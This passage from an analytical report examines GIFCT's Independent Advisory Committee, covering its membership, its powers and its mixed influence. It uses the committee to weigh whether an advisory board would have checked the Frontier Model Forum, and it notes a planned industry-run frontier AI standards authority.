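According to GIFCT's *2025 Annual and Transparency Report* (2026), the committee has 18 members under Jonathan Russell of the Violence Prevention Network. They include academics, civil society groups, and governments such as those of Australia, Germany and the Netherlands. The committee's terms of reference (GIFCT, 2026) require at least 60% of members to come from non-governmental bodies. The committee would not have met that requirement in March 2025, when it had ten members from civil society, eight governments and two international organisations.

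The same document gives the committee several ways to be heard:

- It meets at least quarterly, ahead of the operating board, and writes an annual report on GIFCT's priorities and performance.
- Its chair, who cannot represent a company or a government, has a non-voting seat on the operating board.
- It decides by majority vote but passes on dissenting views.
- The operating board must respond formally to its recommendations.

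The companies still have some influence over the committee, because the operating board endorses new members and GIFCT pays the chair. The committee's chair acknowledged in GIFCT's *Independent Advisory Committee Annual Report 2024 and Forward Plan for 2025* (2025) that the companies may also ignore its advice as long as they explain why.

#### How much influence has it had?

The committee described its own influence as patchy. In GIFCT's *Independent Advisory Committee Annual Report* (2023), it complained that it often could not tell which advice the operating board had accepted. Slow responses were discouraging its civil society members, and it had removed some members for not attending. Its advice had mixed results:

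| Subject | What happened |
|---|---|
| Working groups | GIFCT adopted several recommendations from 2022 |
| New member companies | GIFCT supported most recommendations and grew from 18 to 24 members, but with little gain in diversity |
| Choice of a new executive director | The operating board did not consult the committee, despite repeated requests |
| Annual summits in 2022 and 2023 | GIFCT consulted the committee but did not use its advice on the design |
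| A smaller platform on the operating board by mid-2024 | Members elected Discord and Twitch to the board for 2026 |

In explaining the two elected seats, GIFCT cites *A Human Rights Assessment of the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism* (2021), by BSR, a consultancy on responsible business. Rasmussen recalled in *HRIA Response Letter* (2021) that conversations with committee members and others had helped persuade him, as GIFCT's director, to commission the assessment. BSR found that decision-making power "rests solely with companies" and that a board made up only of the founders could not last. It advised GIFCT to consider giving other groups a share in decisions.

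So the advisers probably had some effect on how GIFCT is governed, although others were also asking for change. The change came more than four years after the assessment, and both new seats went to companies.

Human Rights Watch's *Tech Firms’ Counterterrorism Forum Threatens Rights* (2020) describes a letter from 15 rights groups that feared giving governments seats on the committee would increase the risk of censorship outside the law. They also warned that GIFCT's structure marginalised civil society.

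By 2025 the committee had become less demanding. It replaced the 31 recommendations of its 2023 report with three priorities aligned with GIFCT's strategic plan. The directors may find that advice easier to act on, but advisers who start from the directors' plan are less likely to challenge it. The committee was evidently still dissatisfied with its access, since Russell's letter in GIFCT's latest annual report says that members were "unanimous" in wanting more dynamic and collaborative exchanges with the operating board.

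The comparison with the Frontier Model Forum is imperfect. GIFCT's work affects what people can say online, so the public has an obvious claim to be heard, while much of the Forum's work concerns technical weaknesses that it has good reason to keep secret. GIFCT is also a charity, while the Forum has the tax status of a trade association. But GIFCT spent about $3.2 million in 2025, close to the Forum's second-year revenue of $3 million. A body of the Forum's size, run by some of the same companies, can evidently afford an advisory committee.

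### Would a board have made a difference?

The best argument for a board is that it would have given outsiders a regular chance to question the Forum's priorities. When the Forum dropped social applications from its aims, an adviser who shared Devlin's concerns could have asked why. Russell did much the same in his letter in GIFCT's annual report, arguing that it would be wrong for GIFCT to narrow its remit or slow its development of new tools.

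A board could also have put disagreements on the public record. Outsiders know from a report published by GIFCT's advisers that its companies chose a director without consulting the advisers. The complaint did not change the appointment, but it gave the public some evidence of how the companies treated outside advice. There is no comparable account of the Frontier Model Forum by people who have seen its governance up close.

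Advisers might also have checked on the member firms. GIFCT's *Membership, Independent Advisory Committee* (2025), a call for applicants, lists evaluating whether member companies fulfil their commitments as one of the duties. Advisers to the Forum with the same duty and some access to confidential material could have asked what information the firms were actually exchanging, whereas Wang and colleagues had to rely on what the companies chose to publish.

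On the other hand, the promised board would have had no binding power, so the companies could have gone ahead without its agreement, as GIFCT's operating board did in a decision about its director. The companies would probably also have chosen or at least approved the advisers, and could have left out anyone likely to cause trouble. A compliant board might have been worse than none, because the Forum could have cited it as evidence of outside scrutiny.

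Advisers would also have faced the knowledge gap that Fagan described. The Forum could have shared more with them under confidentiality agreements, but they would have been less free to explain their disagreements in public.

The board's absence probably had little effect on the companies' decisions and a larger effect on what the public can learn about them. The second effect depends on the board's terms, which the founders never set out. A board that could publish its advice and was entitled to a reply would have been a modest check on the companies. Without those rights, it would have added little to the expert workshops the Forum already holds.

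The same questions apply to a newer plan. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, relays a report by The Information that the three companies want to launch their own safety standards body by early 2027. They first wanted federal oversight, but a draft executive order did not get enough support within the Trump administration, and they now intend to go ahead without that oversight. Their model is FINRA, through which US brokerage firms regulate themselves, but FINRA answers to a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission.

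The proposed authority would set standards for certifying outside auditors. These auditors could provide firmer scrutiny than an advisory board if they have access to the companies' internal information and can publish what they find. Stan mentions no seats for outsiders on the authority's governing body, and the companies have not said what enforcement powers it would have.
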